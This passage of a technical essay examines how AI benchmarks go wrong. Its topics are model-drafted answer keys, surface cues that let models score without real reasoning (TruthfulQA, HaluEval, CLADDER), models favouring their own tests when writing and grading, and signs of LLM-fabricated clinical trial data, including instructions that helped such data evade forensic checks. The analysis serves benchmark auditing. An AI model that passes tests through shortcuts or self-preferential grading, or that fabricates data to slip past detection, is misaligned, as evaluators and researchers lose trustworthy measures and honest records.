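2. A program turned the code into pictures. A person inspected each picture and repaired the code where necessary.
3. People added some of the new tables to the pool of examples, so later models built on the layouts of earlier ones. Lompo and Haraoui call this "inspiration" between models.
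4. Another randomly chosen model read the code of a table and wrote three questions with reasoned answers.
5. A jury of five models accepted or rejected each question and answer.

A model reads images only in the first step, when o3 converts the 20 seed images, and mistakes there do no harm. If o3 misread a profit figure, later models would still use only the table's layout, and the questions are about the new tables.

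The picture can still fail to match the cells when the table is drawn. Lompo and Haraoui list tables that ran off the page, text that spilled out of its cell and white text on a white background. In such cases the code holds a value that nobody can see in the picture. The question writers and the jury worked from the code, so only the person who inspected the pictures could catch such errors.

### Answers written from code

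In one published sample, a language model wrote the answer without seeing the picture of the table. The table lists origami folds from several periods, with a colour and a small icon for each. The question asks which fold from Japan's Edo era "is most likely to involve" both diagonal and straight folding. The stored answer is the Fish Base, and the reasoning cites "basecolor" and "oldicon", commands in the LaTeX code. Someone looking at the picture sees an orange cell and a short line. That person might also choose the Fish Base, but the answer is debatable and the key has only one.

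Lompo and Haraoui did not check the tables' facts. They argue that false content can even help, because it pushes models to reason instead of remembering. This is reasonable for most questions, since answers are graded against the table and not the real world. But their prompt allowed question writers to draw on basic general knowledge, which can lead to a different answer than the table does when the table's facts are false.

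### What the jury and the annotators checked

The jury consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and two DeepSeek models, and it decided by majority vote. Each model received the code, the topics, one question and its answer. It had to return "true" only if the code contained a proper table, the content was coherent and on topic, the question was clear, and the table fully supported the answer.

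A majority vote helps most when the jurors make different mistakes. If each of the five jurors independently catches 70% of wrong answers, a majority will catch about 84% of them. If all five miss the same ones, the figure stays at 70%. The jurors shared at least one limitation, since none of them was given the picture.

The published validity rates for the 13 question writers range from 73.4% to 93.1% and average 87%. These rates probably reflect the jury's verdicts before filtering, although Lompo and Haraoui do not say so. If so, the jury found a fault in about one question in eight.

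Two annotators with master's degrees then rated 800 question-answer pairs in the test set from 1 to 5, and 92% received at least 4 from both. The other 8%, or 64 pairs, is the closest published figure to an error rate, but it is rough because a low rating can mean an awkward question as well as a wrong answer. Lompo and Haraoui do not mention removing these pairs. If all 64 answers were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 92%.

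Another experiment roughly measured how much the scores depend on reading the images. Eight models answered the same questions from the tables' code instead of the images, so they could not misread a cell, and scored 6.26 points higher on average. The score of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only from 84.26% to 86.32%. The remaining errors, about 14% of its answers, must come from mistakes in reasoning, the answer key or grading, and the published results do not separate these.

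The same jury also graded the test by comparing each response with the stored answer, which gave it no chance to correct stored answers that were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote part of the benchmark, voted on what to include, took the test and helped to grade it. Models can favour text like their own, but there is no obvious sign of that here. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.62%, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which only took the test.

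### When a model's reading becomes the key

Transcription is common in benchmarks for document parsing, the conversion of page images into text, formulas and tables. For *OmniDocBench*, Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024) collected 981 pages of nine kinds, from textbooks to newspapers and handwritten notes. PaddleOCR drafted the text for the answer key, UniMERNet the formulas and GPT-4o the tables. Annotators then verified every character and corrected tables and formulas with editing tools. Finally, software searched for elements that could not be displayed, and three researchers repaired them. This last step finds broken code but misses wrong figures in tables, because they don't prevent a table from being displayed.

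Wrong readings can be hard to notice because they often make sense. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) found that models given only a page image tended to complete unfinished sentences and make up text where the image was unclear. Supplying text extracted from the PDF file reduced the problem, but a scanned page has no such text.

Errors that annotators miss favour the model that drafted the answer key. Suppose a model misreads 5% of cells and annotators correct four-fifths of those errors, leaving 1% of the key wrong. If the model is later tested and repeats its mistakes, it scores 96%, because the 4% that annotators corrected are marked wrong and the 1% they missed are marked right. A different model that also misreads 5% of cells, but not the same ones, scores about 94%, and a perfect reader scores 99%.

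The drafting model's advantage over an equally good rival is generally about twice the share of answers in the key that are still wrong. It can benefit without ranking first, and a large lead is unlikely to come from these errors alone.

### Whether OmniDocBench favours its drafting models

Ouyang and colleagues tested all three drafting systems, so their results allow a rough check. In the table, edit distance measures how much of the text would have to change to match the key, so lower is better. Higher is better for all the other measures.

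| Content and measure | Drafting system | Its score | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, edit distance | PaddleOCR | 0.055 | GOT-OCR, 0.112 |
| English text, edit distance | PaddleOCR | 0.071 | GPT-4o, 0.020 |
| Formulas, compared as displayed | UniMERNet | 85.0 | GPT-4o, 86.8 |
| Formulas, edit distance of the code | UniMERNet | 0.238 | GPT-4o, 0.282 |
| English tables, similarity | GPT-4o | 72.0 | MinerU, 78.6 |
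| Chinese tables, similarity | GPT-4o | 62.9 | Qwen2-VL-72B, 76.4 |

PaddleOCR's lead in Chinese is too large for its drafts alone to explain. By the rule above, the key would need errors in almost 3% of its Chinese characters, even after people had checked each one. PaddleOCR also wrote the English drafts, but it ranks only fifth of eight in English. GPT-4o does not lead on tables either, although it drafted them. Its scores suggest that annotators changed much of its work, but GPT-4o had to process whole pages in this test and may have had an easier task when drafting.

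The formulas give the best hint of an advantage. LaTeX offers several ways to code the same formula, and an annotator has little reason to rewrite code that displays correctly, so the key can keep UniMERNet's coding style even where it contains no error. UniMERNet ranks first on a measure that compares code and third on one that compares the displayed formulas, as we would expect if the key kept that style. But the evidence is inconsistent, because the commercial program Mathpix ranks first on BLEU, which also compares code.

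A model that drafts a benchmark's answers can also raise the score of a system that contains it. In a supplement to the conference version, *OmniDocBench* (2025) attributes MinerU's trouble with mixed-language text to its text module, PaddleOCR. MinerU had the best English text score for whole pages and led narrowly in Chinese. Several of OmniDocBench's makers also built MinerU. None of this shows that the answer key favours MinerU. A sample that people typed without seeing any draft would settle the question, but Ouyang and colleagues report no such sample, and they do not say how many characters or cells the annotators changed.

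Small errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. LlamaIndex's *OmniDocBench is Saturated, What’s Next for OCR Benchmarks?* reports a top score of 94.6% on version 1.5 of OmniDocBench in early 2026. If faulty answers lowered that system's score by one point, they would account for almost a fifth of the 5.4 points it lacks. Nanonets' *evaluating ocr to markdown systems is fundamentally broken* lists missing words and malformed formulas in OmniDocBench's key, as well as correct formulas that are marked wrong because their code differs from the key's. LlamaIndex and Nanonets both sell or build parsers, so they have an interest in the argument. But OmniDocBench's makers have also revised the annotations between versions, and the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that scores are comparable only within one version.

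### Drafts that reviewers cannot fully correct

olmOCR-Bench, a set of about 1,400 documents from the Allen Institute for AI, limits the problem of coding habits by replacing a full reference text with pass-or-fail tests. A test might check that a certain number appears below a certain heading. *olmOCR 2* (2025) explains that such tests give similar scores to different but equally correct versions of a page, which edit distance often does not.

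Much of olmOCR-bench's answer key came from existing sources rather than a model's reading. According to Voxel51's *olmocr bench*, a page of dataset documentation, the formulas in recent papers came from the papers' own LaTeX files, and the old letters already had human transcriptions. For tables, however, Gemini Flash 2.0 selected the pages and recorded which cells were next to each other, and people reviewed the result. LlamaIndex objects in *olmocr bench review insights and pitfalls on an ocr benchmark* that the benchmark includes only tables that Gemini Flash could consistently parse. If so, reviewing the answers could not remove Gemini's advantage, because the tables it could not consistently parse would be missing from the test.

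Charts pose another difficulty, since many do not print their values. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to read up to ten values from each chart, which people then verified. For charts without printed values, the default tolerance is 1%. Suppose a bar stands for 50 and Gemini reads 51. An annotator may well accept 51, because the two are hard to tell apart by eye. A system that correctly reads 50 then fails, while Gemini passes if it makes the same estimate again.

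Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.8% on the charts, against 30.1% for GPT-5 Mini and 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also beat both models on the tables, which Claude Opus had drafted, so it may simply be better at reading documents. LlamaParse, a product of LlamaIndex, where Zhang and colleagues work, scored highest overall. It combines several models with other tools, and if those models include Gemini or Claude, it may share their tendencies.

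Annotators for ParseBench correct a table by marking a wrong cell and describing the correction in words, because editing the table's code by hand is error-prone. A language model then changes the code, and the annotator checks the result, repeating the process until nothing is left to fix. This makes corrections easier, but someone still has to notice the error.

Other projects try to make errors easier to notice:

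- *MDPBench* (2026) has three models read each part of a page and keeps the version most similar to the other two, before people correct it and an independent reviewer checks it. This removes one model's peculiar mistakes but keeps those that two models share.
- *Dr. DocBench* (2026) sends chemical structures and musical scores to specialists and has two people annotate most pages. If both start from the same draft, they can overlook the same error.
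- *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) shows reviewers the page next to a model's transcription and highlights where it differs from the proposed test. An error that appears in both gets no highlight.
- *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), which describes a parser rather than a benchmark, corrects difficult training pages with a model from outside the pool it already uses, to avoid systematic bias.

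### Tables that existed before the picture

A benchmark can avoid misreadings if its tables already exist as text. *TableVQA-Bench* (Kim, Yim and Song, 2024) took Wikipedia tables from an older set of questions, restored Wikipedia's formatting and captured screenshots. It also rendered some of the tables with random fonts, colours and borders. The answers came with the original questions, so nobody had to read them from an image. As in Visual-TableQA, the images are made from the table text, but here that text comes from outside the benchmark.

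One of its four parts contains tables from companies' annual reports. These tables had no questions, so GPT-4 wrote 250 from their text. It often left out units such as "thousand", which people had to add back. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, scored high on this part partly because GPT-4 wrote the questions. GPT-4V led Google's Gemini Pro Vision by 19 points there. But it also led by 16 and 19 points on the two sets of Wikipedia questions, which people wrote, so any advantage from GPT-4 writing the questions was probably small.

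*MMTABREAL* (Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses people for nearly everything. It contains 500 real tables with logos, flags, maps or charts, and experts wrote 4,021 questions about them. Where a table existed only as a scan, people reconstructed it by hand. Trivedi and colleagues rejected semi-automatic annotation partly because it may introduce model-specific biases.

Human authors also make mistakes. Two reviewers checked every MMTabReal question, which led to corrections in 11.26% of the answers. This is close to the 13% of model-written pairs in Visual-TableQA that failed validation, although the two checks measured different things. Three outsiders then answered or assessed 804 of the MMTabReal questions and agreed with the answer key 96.6% of the time. The extra rounds of review probably contributed as much to the key's quality as the use of human authors.

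*WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 402 real screenshots, scans and photographs of tables from forums and websites. GPT-5.2 drafted eight questions for each image. Annotators wrote or substantially revised more than 95% of the final 928 questions and verified every answer. GPT-5.2 also graded the responses, and in random audits its grades matched human grades about 96% of the time. Despite both roles, it came fifth of 21 models with 46.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67.9%.

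The errors on WildTableBench are another reason to correct transcriptions carefully. Most failures occurred before any reasoning began, because a model looked in the wrong place or misread a cell. In a separate test on 50 spreadsheet images, models were generally less accurate towards the lower right of the table. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably read better. But if the errors in a draft transcription cluster in one corner, annotators who check a random sample of cells will underestimate how many answers depend on a faulty region.

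### Scores on real and generated images

GPT-4o scored 77% on Visual-TableQA, whose tables are invented, and 5.7% on WildTableBench, whose tables are real. The questions and grading also differ, so the images explain only part of the gap. Two other benchmarks allow a closer comparison because they contain both kinds of image.

*HighlightBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use highlighting, underlining and bold type in tables. It combines 266 tables from scientific papers with 180 that a program generated from templates. TableVQA-Bench compares Wikipedia's own formatting with random formatting.

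| Benchmark | Model | Real or original images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlightBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| HighlightBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.7% | 47.6% |
| HighlightBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| HighlightBench | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| TableVQA-Bench | GPT-4V | 42.5% | 52.0% |
| TableVQA-Bench | Gemini Pro Vision | 26.7% | 33.2% |

Generated images were harder for six of the eight models on HighlightBench, but no model did worse on TableVQA-Bench's randomly formatted images than on the originals. Kim and colleagues added the random formatting in case models had seen Wikipedia's pages in training. If models had relied on memory, the original images should have been easier. The questions about the randomly formatted images are a sample of those about the originals, and GPT-4 scored almost the same on both sets when it received the tables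 as text (68.1% and 69.6%). So GPT-4V's 9.5-point gain on the randomly formatted set probably comes mostly from the images.

On HighlightBench, all eight models rank in the same order on real and generated tables. The generated tables would have worked as well as the real ones for choosing the best model, but they would have misled anyone who wanted to know which tasks are hard for the models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82% on retrieving values from generated tables and 60% on real ones, but it scored 33% on identifying the marked cells in generated tables and 57% in real ones. These differences partly cancel out in the overall scores. The two sets also contain different tables and questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

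Lompo and Haraoui trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on the invented tables in Visual-TableQA's training set. Its score on the benchmark's test set rose from 71% to 83%, and it improved on ReachQA, a set of model-generated charts, and on a test of visual mathematics. But it got worse on all four parts of TableVQA-Bench, falling from 69% to 60% on the original Wikipedia images. LLaVA-Next-Llama3-8B, which started from much lower scores, improved on three of the four parts after the same training. At least some of the stronger model's 12-point gain on Visual-TableQA seems specific to that benchmark's kind of tables and answers, since it did not carry over to tables that people had made.

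## Causal-reasoning and truthfulness tests: cues left by the generator

After training on Visual-TableQA, a model did better on that benchmark but worse on tables made by people, possibly because it had learned cues left by the generator. A program that reuses the same templates may give correct answers a typical length, wording or position, and a language model may phrase false answers differently from true ones.

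In this invented example, a system has to choose one of four hotels.

| Hotel | Price per night | Rating | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder House | $90 | 4.0 | Near the park |
| Birch Inn | $120 | 3.5 | Near the station |
| Cedar Lodge | $137 | 4.3 | Quiet rooms two minutes from the station, with a heated pool |
| Dune Hotel | $200 | 4.5 | Has a pool |

The question asks for a hotel near the station with a pool for less than $150, but a reader could pick Cedar Lodge without seeing the question, because it has the longest description and the only price that isn't a multiple of ten. These cues could arise if the makers wrote the correct record carefully and used a script to fill in the others with round prices and stock phrases. If the script also always put the correct record third, a system could learn the position from a few examples. Shuffling the rows would remove that cue but leave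 the price and the description.

An unreliable cue can still raise a system's score. If the correct hotel had the longest description in 70% of tables, a system that always chose the longest would score 70%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Telling true from false without the question

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for such cues in TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A typical question is "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" In the current version, a model chooses between one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. The cues in this benchmark come from the people who wrote it rather than from a program or a model, but the same check applies to generated data.

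Namjoo and colleagues described each answer by six features:

- whether it starts with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "may" or "usually"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

They then used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight, to separate true answers from false ones. They trained it on four-fifths of the pairs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every pair had been tested. Without access to the questions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

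Negation was the strongest cue. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the count of negation words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Some of this imbalance comes from the subject matter, because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not contain such strong cues to the correct answer.

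They ran the same check on 13 other benchmarks and compared them by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 means the features don't help distinguish the two. TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.715. MultiNLI and SNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, had 0.641 and 0.591, while BoolQ and PIQA were close to chance at 0.525 and 0.509.

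Only two benchmarks leaked more than TruthfulQA, and language models wrote the false answers in both. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether systems can spot made-up answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4% on it. Without the features for length and vocabulary, accuracy fell to 54.2%. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval, so those items have the same cue. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with false ones written by a model, the classifier's AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710, so the false answers also differ from the true ones in other ways.

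When true and false answers come from different sources, any difference in style between the sources helps reveal which answers are true. The same could happen in a database where the correct record is real and a model invented the alternatives.

### Cleaning TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues wrote a procedure called Audit-Prune to remove the cues. It finds the pair whose two answers differ most in the directions the classifier relies on, removes that pair, retrains the classifier and repeats. When the classifier's AUC falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53, the procedure puts back any removed pair that does not push the AUC over the limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs.

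The table compares the result with a random selection of the same size and with an older method, AFLite. AFLite removes the items that a set of classifiers can predict most easily from a neural network's representation of the text.

| Version of TruthfulQA | Pairs | Classifier's accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 790 | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Random selection | 476 | 69.2% | 0.715 |
| Cleaned with AFLite | 476 | 58.1% | 0.603 |
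| Cleaned with Audit-Prune | 476 | 52.2% | 0.528 |

This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it removes pairs according to the same six features that the table measures. Other cues may remain. Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a small language model, trained to choose between TruthfulQA's answers without seeing the questions, scored 83%. Some of that score probably reflects knowledge, since a model can often recognise a false statement without the question.

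The cleaned and full versions rank 14 open models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size as the cleaned version averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915.

But cleaning changed what the test covers. Namjoo and colleagues describe the removal as broad because every category kept at least one question. However, only 6 of 22 questions on superstitions and 3 of 16 on nutrition remained, compared with all 11 that depend on the speaker's location. The procedure removes many questions whose true answer is a plain denial, which are an important part of a test about misconceptions. Rewriting the answers would have kept the questions, but someone would have had to check that every new answer was true.

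### Whether tested systems used the cue

A chatbot may not have used a cue even if a classifier can find it. The classifier learned from hundreds of labelled answers, whereas a chatbot may never have been exposed to the benchmark and may answer correctly because its training data covered what happens to watermelon seeds.

Namjoo and colleagues tested part of this by having a language model write 131 new question pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer, hedged and full of negations. They checked every pair against sources. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, each using a different language model's representation of the text. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 26.7% of the new pairs, well below chance, and in 45.0% after training on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA. The improvement was statistically significant for five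 of the nine classifiers. On another 131 pairs written without regard to the cues, cleaning made no significant difference for any classifier.

This is good evidence that systems trained on TruthfulQA learn its cues. It doesn't show how much the cues raised chatbots' published scores. Measuring that would require giving the chatbots the reversed pairs.

### How CLADDER's generator gives answers away

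CLADDER, a 2023 test of causal reasoning, has less obvious cues. Its generator picks a story, a causal graph (a list of which things influence which) and a set of probabilities, computes a yes-or-no answer using the formal rules of causal inference, and turns everything into English. Memorising old questions shouldn't help a model answer a fresh set, but a model can also learn patterns that the generator repeats in every set.

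In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions of ten types and studied the generator's code. One type asks about the average effect of a treatment. A question might state that 40% of patients recover without a drug and 60% with it, and ask whether taking the drug raises the chance of recovery. Comparing the two figures gives the right answer if nothing else affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If healthier patients are more likely to take it, the comparison can mislead, and the graph is meant to show when this happens. In CLADDER, however, the first two probabilities and the wording of the question ("increase" or "decrease") almost always give the right answer, even when the question lists up to seven probabilities.

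The collider-bias questions are even more predictable. They concern two things that have a common effect but do not influence each other, as when both talent and good looks make actors famous. Each question presents a correlation, but the code doesn't use it to set the answer. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether one does not affect the other. These answers are correct, but a system can get them right just by checking for the word "not".

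Clarke and colleagues tested how well such patterns predict the answers by training a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. Its features included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and the presence of phrases such as "more likely". It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

### What fine-tuning gained

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on CLADDER's public questions and tested them on the new ones. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. After 2,000 examples, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000, all exceeded 94%.

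They attribute the gain to shortcuts, with good reason. The random forest scored high using surface features alone. The training rewarded only the final "yes" or "no", so the models saw no worked examples of causal reasoning. And a model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, though the larger one might be expected to learn reasoning more easily.

The gain partly carried over to CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions (what would have happened if something had been different) with similar phrasing. All four models scored about 50% on it before training and between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples, which suggests they learned more than habits peculiar to CLADDER. The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks share some cues, because the random forest, which cannot reason about causes, scored 79.1% on CounterBench.

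### Reasoning or shortcuts in the leading models

CLADDER's questions have been public since 2023, and many sites host copies. Clarke and colleagues therefore think leading models probably saw them in training and learned the same shortcuts. They tried to show this by deleting parts of the questions.

Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The test therefore does not require the graph, but this result does not show how the models answered. A model that understands causes would also score well by comparing the two probabilities if it assumed that no other factors were involved.

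Removing the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. This is stronger evidence of cues, though a model could guess some answers from common sense, because many of CLADDER's stories make it easy to predict which way the effect goes.

Deleting single words had erratic effects. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. A system that applied a general method should not vary like this.

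The results look different when broken down by question type. The table compares the random forest with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, with and without reasoning before it answers.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
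| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

If GPT-5.5 had learned CLADDER's patterns in training, it should do best on collider bias, where a single word determines the answer. Without reasoning, it does little better than chance there. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the outcome follows from the facts without any probabilities, the forest's features are useless, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 94%. It is therefore not relying on the forest's cues, though it may use others that nobody has found. Reasoning before answering also adds 13 points overall, whereas recalling a memorised pattern should take little reasoning.

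CounterBench is the best evidence for the other side. Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested on it scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, at 50.3%. A model that can answer CLADDER's counterfactual questions by reasoning should also be able to answer similar questions on other tests. However, a random forest scores 79% on CounterBench while strong models do no better than guessing, so the answer key may be faulty and may match the wording of the questions more closely than their logic. Checking a sample of the key by hand would help decide between these explanations.

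So the fine-tuned models probably learned mostly shortcuts, and it is unclear whether the leading models also rely on them. Either way, a high score on CLADDER is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because a system that does no causal reasoning can reach 87%.

### TRACTA's built-in audit

Benchmark makers can also look for cues before release. Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026) did so in *TRACTA* for a benchmark of 200 invented event logs, which mix incidents such as cyberattacks and supply delays. One task is to decide whether the events in a log together amount to a serious breakdown.

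At first, each target and location had the same name in every log. A simple classifier given those names scored 0.899 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight. Romei de Socio and colleagues then replaced the names with labels valid only within one log, and the score fell to 0.562. But another simple classifier, which used only how often the labels recurred within a log, scored 0.732, higher than the 0.693 of the Transformer, one of the neural networks they tested on the full event data.

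They state that these checks do not reveal which cues the main models use. Their split of the data left another possible cue. The generator made the logs in pairs, one with a breakdown and one without, with the same sequence of event times in both. In 19 pairs, one log is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

### Favourite digits and missing correlations

Numbers can also show how they were generated. A language model may favour some digits because it writes a number as text, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned in training. A random-number generator set to draw whole numbers evenly makes all final digits equally likely. Columns filled independently of one another lack the correlations found in real data.

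A fake clinical trial from 2023 showed both marks. A group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4, with a tool for running code, to invent data comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. The group wanted to show how easily a model could support a false conclusion, and described the experiment in *JAMA Ophthalmology*. The data favoured one operation, although a real trial in 2010 had found similar results for both.

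The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, examined the data at the request of the journal *Nature*. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), they found patients whose names did not fit their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eye measurements before and after surgery.

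In a separate check, Matthias Wjst's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* lists further flaws. No values were missing, some operations took place at weekends, and a measure of eyesight had only five values. Many patients were 17, which alone would increase the number of ages ending in 7. But Wjst would not expect a high correlation between eyesight before and after the operation, so the missing correlation is weaker evidence than the impossible dates and mismatched names.

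Nobody has established which numbers GPT-4 wrote itself and which its code generated. The uneven digits could come from either source, but missing correlations are typical of code that draws each column independently.

Later models made similar mistakes. For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication, including repetitive last digits and correlations below 0.1. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these signs. Only 14 of 304 tests (5%) found signs of fabrication in its 12 datasets, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. A benchmark maker could use similar instructions to produce more realistic data, but they would remove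 only the signs listed in them.

Unusual digit patterns in invented records matter when a question mixes those records with real ones, but not when every record has the same patterns. Suppose 20% of real ages end in 7 or 8, but 40% of invented ages do, and a system must tell which of two patient records is real. If exactly one age ends in 7 or 8, the system picks the other record, and otherwise it guesses. It will be right 60% of the time using only the last digit of the age, and more often if other fields have similar patterns.

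### Models tested on their own questions

A model that generates a benchmark may also have an advantage when it takes the test. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this self-bias in seven models. Each model wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, then took the tests written by all seven. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of all seven to get a relative score. A model's self-bias is its relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-made benchmark.

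The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the seven models average 60% on a test, that is about six percentage points in mathematics and three and a half in language understanding.

To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues varied one element at a time.

| Possible cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
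| Choice of topics | The model's questions, rephrased and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini in place of people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of wording | Human questions rephrased by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers matter most because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, as with drafted transcriptions of document images. Stylistic cues like those in HaluEval matter much less here.

The human benchmarks are an imperfect baseline. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had already seen the questions in them. This raises those models' relative scores on the human benchmarks, which makes their self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

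Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by having the models pool their topics, rephrase each other's questions and see each other's answers before settling on the answer key. The researchers then combined the seven tests, giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the overall ranking. Self-bias fell almost to zero, and the correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. As with Visual-TableQA's jury, this approach works best when the models make different mistakes.

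*Silencer* covers models that write a test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) covers models that also grade it, mainly in machine translation, and finds that the biases from writing and grading compound. Every model ranked itself first, and higher than its peers ranked it. The bias was a particular problem in languages with little training data, where each model's texts were repetitive in their own way. More varied source texts reduced the bias, but by different amounts for each model. A leading model could still reliably test much weaker open models, because the difference in quality was larger than the bias.

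## TREK and Era by Eon: invented data built to be consistent

The cues in CLADDER and HaluEval were unintended. TREK, the travel-planning benchmark, and Era by Eon, a generator of fictional companies, aim to plan every value and use programs to check the result. Qi and colleagues claim only that TREK's data is controlled, and they call control "the stronger property" for certifying that a plan works. Control makes grading more reliable, but there is much less evidence that scores on controlled data predict performance on real bookings or business records.

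### How scripts build TREK's world

Qi and colleagues used language models only to design templates and rules. For hotels and attractions, a model proposed name patterns, such as an adjective followed by a type of landmark and a city suffix. Scripts then generated all the records: 107,195 flights, 55,814 attractions, 39,396 hotels and 10,125 rental cars. The 375 cities and their airports are real and come from OurAirports, a public database. Because no language model wrote the records, they contain no partly memorized facts about real hotels.

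The scorer and the agents' tools share the same rules. To decide whether a traveller can get from one event to the next on the same day, the scorer finds the distance *d* in kilometres and takes the shorter of two times, in minutes:

- by land, 15 + *d*, with a minimum of 45
- by air, 180 + 60*d*/700

Two museums 100 km apart need a gap of 115 minutes, and two cities 700 km apart need four hours. Agents can call the scorer's formula as a free tool to check these gaps beforehand. All trips use direct flights, which avoids the layovers that T1's rule for arrival times ignores.

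Consistent values can still be unrealistic. Every five-star hotel in TREK has a restaurant rated 5.0. For other hotels, the script follows the distribution of scores in about 100,000 real restaurant reviews, two-thirds of which gave five stars. But a restaurant's rating is an average of many reviews, so real ratings vary much less than single reviews. The script's rule for five-star hotels also lets an agent pass one check without reading any ratings. When a request describes the traveller as a "foodie", the hotel's restaurant must score at least 4.0, so an agent that always books five-star hotels meets the requirement.

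### Requests that are impossible by design

To make 800 requests, a script fills sentence templates with cities, budgets and types of traveller. Of these, 533 are feasible and 267 are provably infeasible, with 89 for each of three causes:

- The request names a hotel, attraction or type of car that the database does not contain.
- No direct flight serves a required leg of the trip.
- The budget is too low.

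To set a budget that is too low, the script multiplies the trip's lowest possible cost by a random factor between 0.55 and 0.92. If a trip costs at least $2,000, the budget falls between $1,100 and $1,840. The agent must refuse and give the right reason. The scorer works out that reason from the database instead of reading it from a stored label. Qi and colleagues also kept only requests whose computed result matched the intended one, a check that UGEN's labels did not have.

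But a program can prove only what its rules state, and the rules may be wrong. An earlier version of TREK had a hand-written list of nineteen pairs of traveller types that supposedly conflicted, such as disabled travellers and nightlife enthusiasts, or elderly travellers and solo women. Qi and colleagues checked the pairs against all 105,335 hotels, attractions and cars. For each pair, between 2,327 and 6,269 records suited both types, and the median for permitted pairs was 5,529 records. They dropped the list, noting that several pairs reflected stereotypes and that the rules would have penalised correct plans. TREK now excludes only logical contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of four, and the pairing of budget with luxury travel.

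The audit shows that TREK's database can satisfy these combinations, which is all that closed-world grading requires. The audit is not evidence about real hotels, because the scripts decided which facilities occur together in the database.

### What the reference plans prove

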